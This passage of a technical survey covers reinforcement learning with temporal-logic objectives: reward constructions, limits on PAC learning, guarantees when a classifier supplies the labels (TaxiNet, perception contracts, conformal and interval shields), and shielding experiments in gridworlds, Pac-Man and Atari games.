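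*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) credits Sadigh and colleagues with first proposing LTL, in 2014, as an objective for model-free learning, in which the learner never estimates P. They translated the formula into a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often and transitions in Gᵢ infinitely often. Each pair had its own reward function, which gave a positive reward for transitions in Gᵢ, a penalty for those in Bᵢ and zero for all others. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also satisfies it with probability 1, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to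 1.

Hahn and colleagues found two counterexamples. One uses the flaw just described, and it arises even when the automaton has a single pair and no penalties. The other has two pairs and takes place on a grid of four cells. In terms of the delivery robot, the start cell has depot 0 beside it and depot 1 below it, and the cell diagonally opposite is forbidden. The formula is

(FG depot₀ ∨ FG depot₁) ∧ G ¬forbidden

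In each cell the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which succeeds with probability 1 because both possible destinations are depots.

However, the automaton has a separate pair for each depot, and the learner must use the rewards of one pair. Under the rewards for depot 0, a robot that lands in depot 1 gains nothing by resting there, so it moves on and enters the forbidden cell with probability p. Its best chance of settling in depot 0 is 1/(2 − p). Under the other pair, its best chance of settling in depot 1 is 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both are 2/3. Neither reward function leads to the policy that always succeeds.

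### The repair

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no penalties and no pairs to choose between. They also added an absorbing state t, called a sink, to the product and rewarded the learner only for reaching it. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before.

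A run that takes infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, whether it takes one every step or one every ten steps. In the comparison above, the steady policy now scores 1 and the gamble 0.5, which are their true probabilities of satisfying the formula. A run that takes only k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, this is about 18% if ζ = 0.99 and 0.2% if ζ = 0.9999. The error shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

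Their proof requires (1 − ζ) · f < d. Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles in an end component, and d is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the best suboptimal one. Both depend on P, which the learner does not have. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls this the method's main drawback and notes that practitioners simply choose a large ζ.

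If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, but a low ζ can mislead a learner with limited data. Hahn and colleagues tested an MDP with two chains of states. One had accepting transitions along the way but none afterwards, and the other had none until its end, where they recurred forever. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, gave the two chains equal values when ζ was near 0. Its estimate for the wrong chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

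When ζ is high, the learner receives its reward very late and needs long episodes. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, rearrange the rewards so that they come sooner. Olivieri and colleagues address the scarcity of rewards by reusing a run that ended in the wrong place as a successful example for the goal it did reach.

### What discounted rewards cannot express

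Alur and colleagues prove that not every temporal-logic formula has a discounted reward machine, and that even "eventually reach the goal" has none. Such machines would be convenient because most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards.

Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, multiplied by 0.99 for every step of delay. One route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. A second route is certain to reach it eventually, but the chance of arriving at each step is only 1 in 1,000. The second route satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the first, but its expected discounted reward is only about 0.09, compared with 0.9. A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but it would fail with a still slower route, and the learner isn't given the speed of the routes. More elaborate rewards don't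 help, because the theorem covers every discounted reward machine. It also holds for safety formulas.

Average rewards do better, because a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival has a long-run average equal to the probability of arriving. For "return to the depot again and again" (GF depot), Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only the labels works in every MDP, because a policy can satisfy the formula while visiting the depot very rarely. They left open whether a machine adapted to the states and actions of a particular MDP could work, and whether any algorithm converges to an optimal policy for all LTL formulas without extra information about the MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) reports a positive answer to both questions. It uses reward machines to translate the formulas into average rewards while preserving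 optimal policies, and it gives an algorithm that learns such policies in the limit, which guarantees nothing about the policy after any particular number of samples.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The usual standard for finite training is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but the same number must suffice for every transition function P. Algorithms for discounted rewards meet this standard.

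Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H label sets of any trace settle whether the trace satisfies it. For example, "no collision in the next 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬collision is not, because a trace with no collision so far can still violate it.

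Suppose the delivery robot repeatedly leaves its yard by one of two gates. One gate is safe, and at the other the robot hits someone with probability 1/n on each trip. The learner is not told which gate is safe or how large n is. Always using the safe gate satisfies G ¬collision with probability 1. A robot that always uses the other gate completes t trips without a collision with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵗ. This tends to 0 as t grows, so the robot eventually hits someone with probability 1, however large n is.

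Before the first collision, the training record contains nothing that distinguishes the gates. N training trips pass without a collision with probability at least (1 − 1/n)ᴺ. The learner can then only guess, and whatever method it uses to guess, there is one arrangement of the gates for which it is wrong at least half the time. Its probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/n)ᴺ for that arrangement. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

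N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − 1/n)

The table gives the smallest N that meets this condition for δ = 0.05.

| Collision probability at the dangerous gate | Training trips needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million |

The number grows roughly in proportion to n. Every row has the same states, actions, ε and δ, so a PAC bound would have to give the same number for every row and every larger n. However large that number is, the robot will probably complete all its training trips without a collision if n is large enough.

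Yang and colleagues derive this inequality for "eventually reach h", in an MDP where one action occasionally leads to h and the other occasionally leads to a dead end. They show that for every formula that is not finitary, some choice of MDP and labels makes learning it at least as hard. When they ran several published algorithms and lowered the probability of the decisive transition from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. Alur and colleagues separately prove the impossibility for safety formulas, using an MDP closer to the two gates, in which one action is harmless and the other eventually leads to a violation.

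Alur and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is still nearly the best in reality. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but G ¬collision is not. If the chance of a collision at a gate rises from 0 to 10⁻⁹, the value of always using that gate drops from 1 to 0.

### Ways round the limit

A one-in-a-billion risk may hardly matter for a robot that will make 10,000 trips, and a bounded horizon makes this precise. Suppose the formula forbids collisions only during those trips, and the builders accept ε = 0.01. If the collision probability at a gate is below one in a million, the total risk is below 1%, so either gate is acceptable. The learner only has to detect a gate more dangerous than that. It can make three million trips through one gate, keep using that gate if no collision occurs, and otherwise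 switch to the other. If the first gate is too dangerous, these trips will reveal it with probability 95%. The number of trips no longer depends on n.

Yang and colleagues prove that this works for every finitary formula, by converting the formula into a reward problem with a fixed horizon. The builders give up any requirement on trip 10,001, so the guarantee ends at the horizon, as it does for a probabilistic shield. The learner may also have to cause a collision to identify the dangerous gate, so most builders would want to train it in a simulator.

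*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) keeps the temporal operators but gives later events less weight. Small errors in the transition probabilities then cause only small errors in a policy's value, and the paper outlines a PAC algorithm that needs no further assumptions. But discounting changes the meaning of the formula. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an event at step 500 has a weight of less than 1%, so "always" counts a late collision much less than an early one. Perez and colleagues object that such logics have "significantly different semantics". *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives* makes the related point that, in reward schemes with a parameter such as ζ, the learner optimises a proxy at any fixed value of the parameter. The proxy is guaranteed to agree with the formula only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

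Perez and colleagues keep the original meaning of the formula but require extra knowledge about the MDP. They use the ε-recurrence time T, which measures how soon a run shows its permanent behaviour. Under a given policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. T is the smallest number of steps in which the run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For the whole MDP, T is the largest of these values among policies that choose each action from the current state alone. At a gate with collision probability 1/1,000, if a collision ends the run and ε = 0.1, T is about 2,300 steps. T grows with n, as the impossibility proof requires.

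The ω-PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action k times in a state, it treats the action as leading straight to success, which makes the policy explore it. After k tries, it uses the observed frequencies. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops once it has made k tries of every action in every state where the policy could take that action within T steps. Perez and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

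The user has to supply T or an upper limit on it. If the user knows only p_min, the smallest transition probability above zero, Perez and colleagues give the limit

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

where |S| is the number of states. This can be far too high. For a two-state version of the gate example, with p_min = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 12 million steps instead of 2,300. With ten states and the same p_min, it exceeds 10³¹. If the user claims a p_min of 1/1,000 and the real one is 1/1,000,000, the guarantee does not apply.

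Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure performance during learning instead of only at the end. Let v* be the best possible probability of satisfying the formula, and vₖ the probability under the policy used in episode k. The regret after K episodes is the total shortfall:

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

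Their algorithm keeps R(K) at most on the order of √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to 0. Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on that average by a factor of about ten. They describe this as the first such result for LTL.

The core algorithm handles formulas of the form ¬avoid U goal. In each episode, it estimates a plausible range for each transition probability, finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable values, and runs that policy until a deadline. The deadline stops policies that would otherwise run forever, and the proof shows that the share of episodes that fail to finish in time shrinks as learning continues. For other LTL formulas, Majumdar and colleagues first learn which transitions are possible, using a lower bound on p_min, and then reduce the task to the same form.

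This method needs a finite MDP, a lower bound on p_min and a reset to the starting state for each new episode. A simulator can provide the reset, but a robot cannot undo a collision with a pedestrian. Individual episodes, especially early ones, can still go badly when the average is low.

### Failure with correct labels

In the gate example, the formula, the condition for *collision* and the sensor are all correct, but a learner with a fixed number of training trips can still end up using the dangerous gate. Better labels would not prevent this. Unlike a missed label, the failure is visible afterwards, because *collision* appears in the trace when the robot hits someone.

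The practical importance of the impossibility theorems is less certain, because they cover every possible MDP, including ones built to defeat the learner. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier. Even a little knowledge of the environment helps. If engineers know that a collision is possible at one gate and impossible at the other, a shield can block the dangerous gate without any training trips. Without such knowledge, "always" and "eventually" over unlimited time remain hard to learn even with perfect labels.

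## What can be guaranteed when a classifier supplies the labels

The theorems about shields and learning assume that every label is correct. On a real robot, a classifier, such as a neural network that reads camera images, supplies some of the labels and sometimes gets them wrong. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.001 and a trip lasts 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that the classifier is either right throughout the trip or wrong throughout, the probability is 0.1%.

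Both classifiers make one error per trip on average, but we can infer little from the average about how many trips are free of errors. Real errors tend to come in runs, because camera frames taken a moment apart look alike. This makes a majority vote over three successive frames less effective. The vote would be wrong about three times in a million if errors were independent, but once in a thousand, the same as without voting, if they were perfectly correlated.

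The timing of a classifier's errors matters more than their average rate. Suppose the errors are independent and average 0.001 per step over a 1,000-step trip, and a pedestrian is in the delivery robot's path for 10 of those steps. If errors are equally likely at every step, the classifier has a 1% chance of missing the pedestrian at least once. If errors occur only during those 10 steps, its error rate there is 10%, and the chance of at least one miss is 65%.

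The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the classifier misses a pedestrian, the shield lets the robot drive on, whereas a false alarm, where it reports a pedestrian who is not there, makes the shield block a safe action. On a pavement a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, but on a fast road sudden braking can cause a crash, and too many false alarms keep the robot from reaching its destination. A single error rate does not distinguish the two kinds of error, so in the example a classifier that never reports a pedestrian is right at 99% of steps even though it misses every pedestrian.

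### Turning a confusion matrix into a model

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true state, how often a classifier gave each possible answer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses such tables to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The paper divides the distance into five positions, from far left to far right, and the heading into left, straight and right.

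The TaxiNet study used 11,108 labelled images. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was heading straight, and TaxiNet read 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing by 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The study's model replaces the camera and the network with a random reading at each step, drawn from these probabilities when the aircraft is heading straight. Together with the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves, this forms a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices. A model checker then calculates the probability that, within a given number of steps, the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

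The model can also be used to work out which misreadings are dangerous. For each of four states, the table gives the probability, calculated from the published model, that a misreading takes the aircraft past a limit in a single step.

| True position and heading | Position read correctly | Chance of passing a limit in one step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 84% | 0 | No single action passes a limit |
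| Centre, right | 84% | 9.5% | TaxiNet reads the heading as left, and the controller turns further right |
| Far left, straight | 25% | 0.8% | TaxiNet reads "centre, heading right", and the controller turns left |
| Far left, left | 25% | 1.6% | TaxiNet reads "centre, straight", and the controller drives straight on |

TaxiNet usually gets the position wrong at the far left, but about half of these errors are harmless because the controller responds the same way to "left" and "far left". The most dangerous of the four states is on the centre line, where the position readings are most accurate. An aircraft that has drifted to the left always passes through this state on its way back. Per-image accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of where the system is at risk.

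The model checker's result is exact for the model, but the probabilities in the model are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the result, though their tool could not go beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals ignore confusions that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet read none of the 398 far-left images as "right", but if the true rate of this confusion were 0.75%, a sample of 398 images would contain no instance about 5% of the time. If TaxiNet makes this error when the aircraft is at the far left and heading straight, the aircraft will usually turn off the taxiway.

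The assumption most likely to fail is that the images are independent samples from unchanging conditions. The model draws a new reading at each step, as if the light and weather changed at random, whereas glare on a real taxiway may last for many steps. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem by building a separate perception model for each environmental condition. This helps with the conditions that engineers have collected images for.

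### Bounding the error by region

Engineers can ask how large an error the controller can tolerate in each state, rather than estimate how often the classifier errs. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) note that it is hard to define a lane in terms of pixels but easy to require that a car stay in its lane. For each state of the car, they define a set of readings, fit its centre to data from the network, and make the set as large as the safety requirement allows. The controller is provably safe as long as every reading lies inside the set for the current state, but the evidence that the network's readings do so is only statistical. The match between readings and sets exceeded 90% in some conditions and was poor in parts of the state space.

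Later work calls such a map from states to sets of readings a perception contract. In the definition used by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a contract M assigns a set M(x) to each true state x and must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the perception system's reading lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller receives arbitrary readings from M(x), the system still meets its safety requirement.

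Larger sets make conformance easier and correctness harder. Li and colleagues use regression to find the centre of each set and then choose a radius that covers a given share of the data. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the true share is at most ε below the measured one, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 34,500, and they used 40,000.

The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun could vary. When the algorithm could not prove a landing safe, it divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed lighting conditions in which perception was poor and fitted a new contract. After 12 rounds it had a contract that satisfied the correctness condition, with a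 measured conformance of 92.4%. The removed conditions included some with almost normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings.

All 30 test landings within the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated the requirement. The contract therefore separated good lighting from bad quite well. However, the theorem covers only landings in which every reading conforms, and about 400 of the 30,000 readings from the safe landings did not. For the landings that contained those readings, the evidence of safety comes from the simulations. One of the 30 landings also left the region calculated in the proof, though it stayed within the required boxes.

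Conformance at every step is thus the premise most likely to fail. Even with 92.4% conformance over the whole approach, most of the errors could occur just before touchdown. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a vehicle can often tolerate an occasional misreading, because its position changes smoothly and the next reading can correct the error. This is plausible for isolated errors but less reassuring if several occur in a row.

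A contract of this kind starts from the true state, which the controller does not know while running. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps each reading to a bound on its error, which the controller can allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) likewise uses a contract to work back from an observation to the states that could have produced it.

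### Giving the shield a set of possible states

A shield can also allow for uncertainty if the classifier returns a set of possible states instead of a single state. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the size of this set. Engineers run the classifier on labelled calibration images that were not used in training and record the score it gives the true state in each image. They choose a cut-off that the true state's score passes in, for example, 95% of the images. In use, the set contains every state whose score passes the cut-off. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least 95%.

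In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues pass this set to a shield, which permits an action only if it would be permitted in every state in the set. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that replaced the aircraft on a simulated taxiway, using 5,500 images. The shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with one that relied on a single reading. But at confidence levels of 99% and above, the sets became so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck with no permitted action.

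The 95% guarantee is an average over all states. Suppose the sets miss the true state 2% of the time near the centre line and 32% of the time at the far left. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centre line and 10% from the far left, the average miss rate is 5%. On a windy day, when the aircraft spends half its time at the far left, the average rises to 17%, although the classifier is no worse at either position. A shield can cause a similar shift by changing which states the robot visits. Scarbro and colleagues calibrate on data from a robot that has no shield and acts at random, so they do not prove the safety guarantee they were aiming for. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process.

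Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each state. From labelled data, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each reading in each true state. During the run, the shield tracks every probability distribution over the states that is compatible with these intervals and the readings so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under all of these distributions.

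In their small example there are two states, and the probability of being in state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading then arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

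They prove that if the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps the system safe when the shield is given the true state. In their test models, γ = 1. For a version of the taxiing task with β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 36%. In simulation, between 66% and 73% of runs avoided failure at this setting. The guarantee shrinks quickly with time. Over 1,000 steps, even β = 0.999 gives only 37%, because the risk compounds at each step, as it does for the independent label errors that reach 63% in the opening example.

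The simulations also show that a cautious shield can prevent many runs from finishing. Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on the taxiing task, setting each to minimise failures. With the conformal shield, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, so only 2% finished. With their own shield, 32% failed, 46% got stuck and 22% finished. Neither result would be acceptable at an airport. On a related version of the task, the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues, which ignores how likely each misreading is, blocked almost every run from the first step.

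Separate error rates for each state remain valid when the aircraft visits the states in different proportions, but not when something such as rain on the lens changes the rates themselves. The intervals allow for the limited size of the sample, but if rain pushes an error rate outside its interval, the guarantee no longer applies. For the interval shield, the premise most likely to fail is that each error rate stays within its interval. For the conformal shield, a change in either the rates or the states visited is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

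### Formulas about what the detector reports

Temporal logic can also describe the output of the perception system. *Signal temporal logic* works with numerical signals, but an object detector produces a changing list of objects, each with a position and an outline. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for such data. Its formulas describe how objects relate in space and how these relations change over time. The outlines can be rectangles in an image or solid shapes in three dimensions.

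For example, a formula might require that the box around a pedestrian cover at least half of that pedestrian's box from the previous frame. If a box 40 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways, it still covers 75% of its former area and passes. If the detector loses the pedestrian for one frame, the formula fails. A program can check this on recorded data without knowing where the pedestrian really was.

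The check gives a definite result for the recorded data but guarantees nothing about the next drive. It also detects only errors that show up as inconsistencies. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in every frame, its labels are consistent, and no formula of this kind about pedestrians would fail. Such formulas are therefore better at finding brief errors than lasting ones. To catch lasting errors, engineers have to add the objects' true positions and classes to the data.

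### Where the true labels come from

To measure an error rate, engineers need labelled data that they treat as the truth, and they must assume that the data match the conditions in which the system will operate. The failed landings in the excluded lighting show what can happen when they don't match. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) checks for this match in a separate step. The method first builds a model of perception from sample runs and proves a temporal-logic property of that model, then tests whether the guarantee holds in the deployment environment.

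Data from the right environment can still carry the wrong labels. Let c be the classifier's label for a situation, a the annotator's label, and m the label that matches what people mean by the word. Then

P(c ≠ m) ≤ P(c ≠ a) + P(a ≠ m)

The methods above bound the first term on the right, which is the detection error relative to the annotators. The second term contains the definition error and any slips by the annotators. Suppose the classifier's labels for *collision* differ from the annotators' at 0.1% of steps, and the annotators' condition differs from what pedestrians mean by the word at 2%. The classifier is then wrong in the pedestrians' sense at between 1.9% and 2.1% of steps, but the measured error rate is 0.1% because the test data contain only the annotators' labels. If further training eliminated the measured error at every step, the classifier would still be wrong in the pedestrians'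 sense at 2% of steps.

The case studies mostly avoid this difficulty because their labels are positions and angles, which a simulator can supply exactly, but someone still has to choose the limits. In the taxiing study, Boeing's limit of 8 metres came from the dimensions of the taxiway. If engineers measure that distance to the middle of the aircraft, a wheel could be on the grass while the aircraft is still within the limit. The confusion matrix and the calculated probability of failure would be the same whether or not the wheel was on the grass.

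Labels such as "stop sign" have no such numerical definition. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues note in *CAMUS* (2019) that researchers have no properties to verify for perception systems because nobody can formally specify which images may occur. They propose using a simulator as the specification, since it records which objects it drew. A proof can then cover every image the simulator could generate, but its meaning depends on how the simulator's developers chose to draw a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the written definition with a second neural network trained to recognise stop signs, and suggests that regulators could supply such reference networks. A proof would then show that the two networks agree, and any error in how the reference network's training data defines a stop sign would carry over.

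*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, argues that engineers should start with a requirement for the whole system and derive from it what the perception component has to do, so that nobody needs to define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), which Seshia co-wrote, applies this to lane keeping. A verifier searches simulations for cases in which the whole system fails. The program uses these cases to learn a simple model of the perception errors and designs a new controller to cope with them, then the search starts again.

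This approach works well when the requirement for the whole system is about distances, as in lane keeping, taxiing and landing. It also draws attention to the errors that affect safety, unlike average accuracy. But "stop at every stop sign" is also a requirement for the whole system, and someone still has to decide whether it applies to a sign half hidden by a tree or one held by a road worker.

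## Simulator experiments in which the labels are given

A simulator stores the position of every object it draws, so a program can look up whether two objects have collided instead of inferring it from an image. Researchers who test shields and policies trained to follow a formula in simulators can therefore rule out detection errors. If an agent still breaks a rule, the cause must be the formula, the condition that defines a label, the shield's model or the learning. Most of the shielding experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and their learners are small by today's standards.

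### Shields in small worlds

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on the water tank and in three other settings. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On a second, 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid another robot that circled the centre. Computing each shield took two seconds or less. Only unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A large penalty for violations worked less well than a shield. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot trained with this penalty never reached the highest score, although one with ordinary penalties did.

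The next setting was a simulated car that had to drive clockwise round a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. Since the car moved 3 pixels per step, a car heading straight for a wall triggered this label about 20 steps before it would hit the wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

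The last setting was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shield prevented every violation and left the learner's score unchanged. The learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state. Without that access, it would have needed a classifier to read the oxygen level from the screen.

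### Pac-Man and the limits of looking ahead

Jansen and colleagues tested their probabilistic shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The player gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The table gives the results over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
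|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ended only when Pac-Man had collected every dot or a ghost had caught it. Even with the shield, a ghost therefore caught it in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. The shield still helped Pac-Man survive longer in the largest maze. Before the final penalty, Pac-Man earned about 840 points per game there with the shield and 371 without.

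The label *caught* was exact in all these games, because the program only had to compare positions. The failures came from the calculation. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which Jansen and colleagues explain is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled by three or four ghosts. They also loosened the shield whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress, which allowed riskier moves. A longer horizon would have required a lot of computation. In one maze, the full game has about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots reduces this to about 10¹², but the program could handle that reduced model only by splitting it into many smaller models of about a million states each.

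In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. It completed its deliveries in 16% of runs without a shield. The rate rose to 31%, 59% and 71% when the shield covered the two, four and eight crossings nearest the exit. With eight crossings covered, the other 29% of runs ended in a collision, and covering more crossings added little.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

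Carr and colleagues used six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe the whole state. In some it had to reach a goal past hazards or moving robots; in others it had to catch an opponent or collect rocks. They trained a standard algorithm, REINFORCE, for 5,000 episodes on each task and counted the episodes with a violation. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
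|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes contained a violation. The zeros are consistent with the theorem about shields based on sets of possible states. Giving the learner this set without the shield helped it learn but did not make it safe. In the last two rows, the agent trained with a full shield for 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either removed the shield at once or applied it with gradually decreasing probability, which exposed the agent to the consequences of forbidden actions a few at a time.

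The shield also made rewards easier to find. In a task called Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with a shield it reached the goal after about 47 steps. In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from 1% to 8%. It often blocked nothing, and the collisions it did prevent were rare even without it. In Avoid, an agent without help from the model learned to stay in a corner where no robot could reach it. It scored −100, while the best policy scores 991.

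The agent in these experiments was uncertain which state it was in, but the model specified in advance which states were bad. When Carr and colleagues let the agent observe the full state, it quickly learned the best policy on all six tasks, even without a shield.

### Forty-two rules for Atari games

Researchers usually rank game-playing agents by their average score, which can hide rare or serious mistakes. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games to test whether the best agents of the time also followed simple rules. One general rule was not to lose lives, and one for *Freeway* was that the player's duck must avoid the cars. A program ran each agent from every start the test environment could produce and labelled every state the agent visited as safe or unsafe.

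All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for every agent. Those four were so easy that an agent making random moves satisfied each of them more than half the time. The failures did not match what people find difficult. Some agents never died in games where human players often do, but every agent overheated its gun in *Assault*, although it could have prevented this by stopping fire for a moment.

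These agents had learned only to maximise their scores, without being given the rules. A single violation in any variation counted as a failure. The result shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an agent obeys a rule, but it doesn't show how well an agent can follow a rule it has been given.

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that needs no abstraction of the game. Before each move, it tries every sequence of the next few moves in the emulator and excludes any move that could lead to a violation. The agent then makes the move it rates highest among the rest. With 18 possible moves, looking three steps ahead means trying up to 5,832 sequences. According to the paper's longer preprint, three steps were enough to repair every "shallow" property, meaning one the agent can always satisfy by acting differently within the last ten frames. The shield also repaired some harder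 properties that the agents already satisfied in most runs.

In *Bowling*, by contrast, the ball may miss the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, so such a short search can't prevent the miss. The method also relies on trying a move in the emulator and then restoring the earlier state. A delivery robot would need an accurate simulator of the street to do the same.

The labels came from the number of lives, changes in the score and the picture on the screen. Reading the picture is much easier here than in camera footage, because the emulator always draws the same state in the same way. Deciding what to call unsafe was harder. In the preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues describe their selection as "highly subjective", and one of their *Bowling* properties marks every throw that is not a strike as unsafe. A different selection could have changed the count of 24 without any change in how the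 agents played.

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the emulator with a model of the game that the agent learned from experience. In preliminary results on a few games, the agent committed fewer violations and sometimes learned faster. It still received the safety label of each state from outside.

### One policy for many formulas

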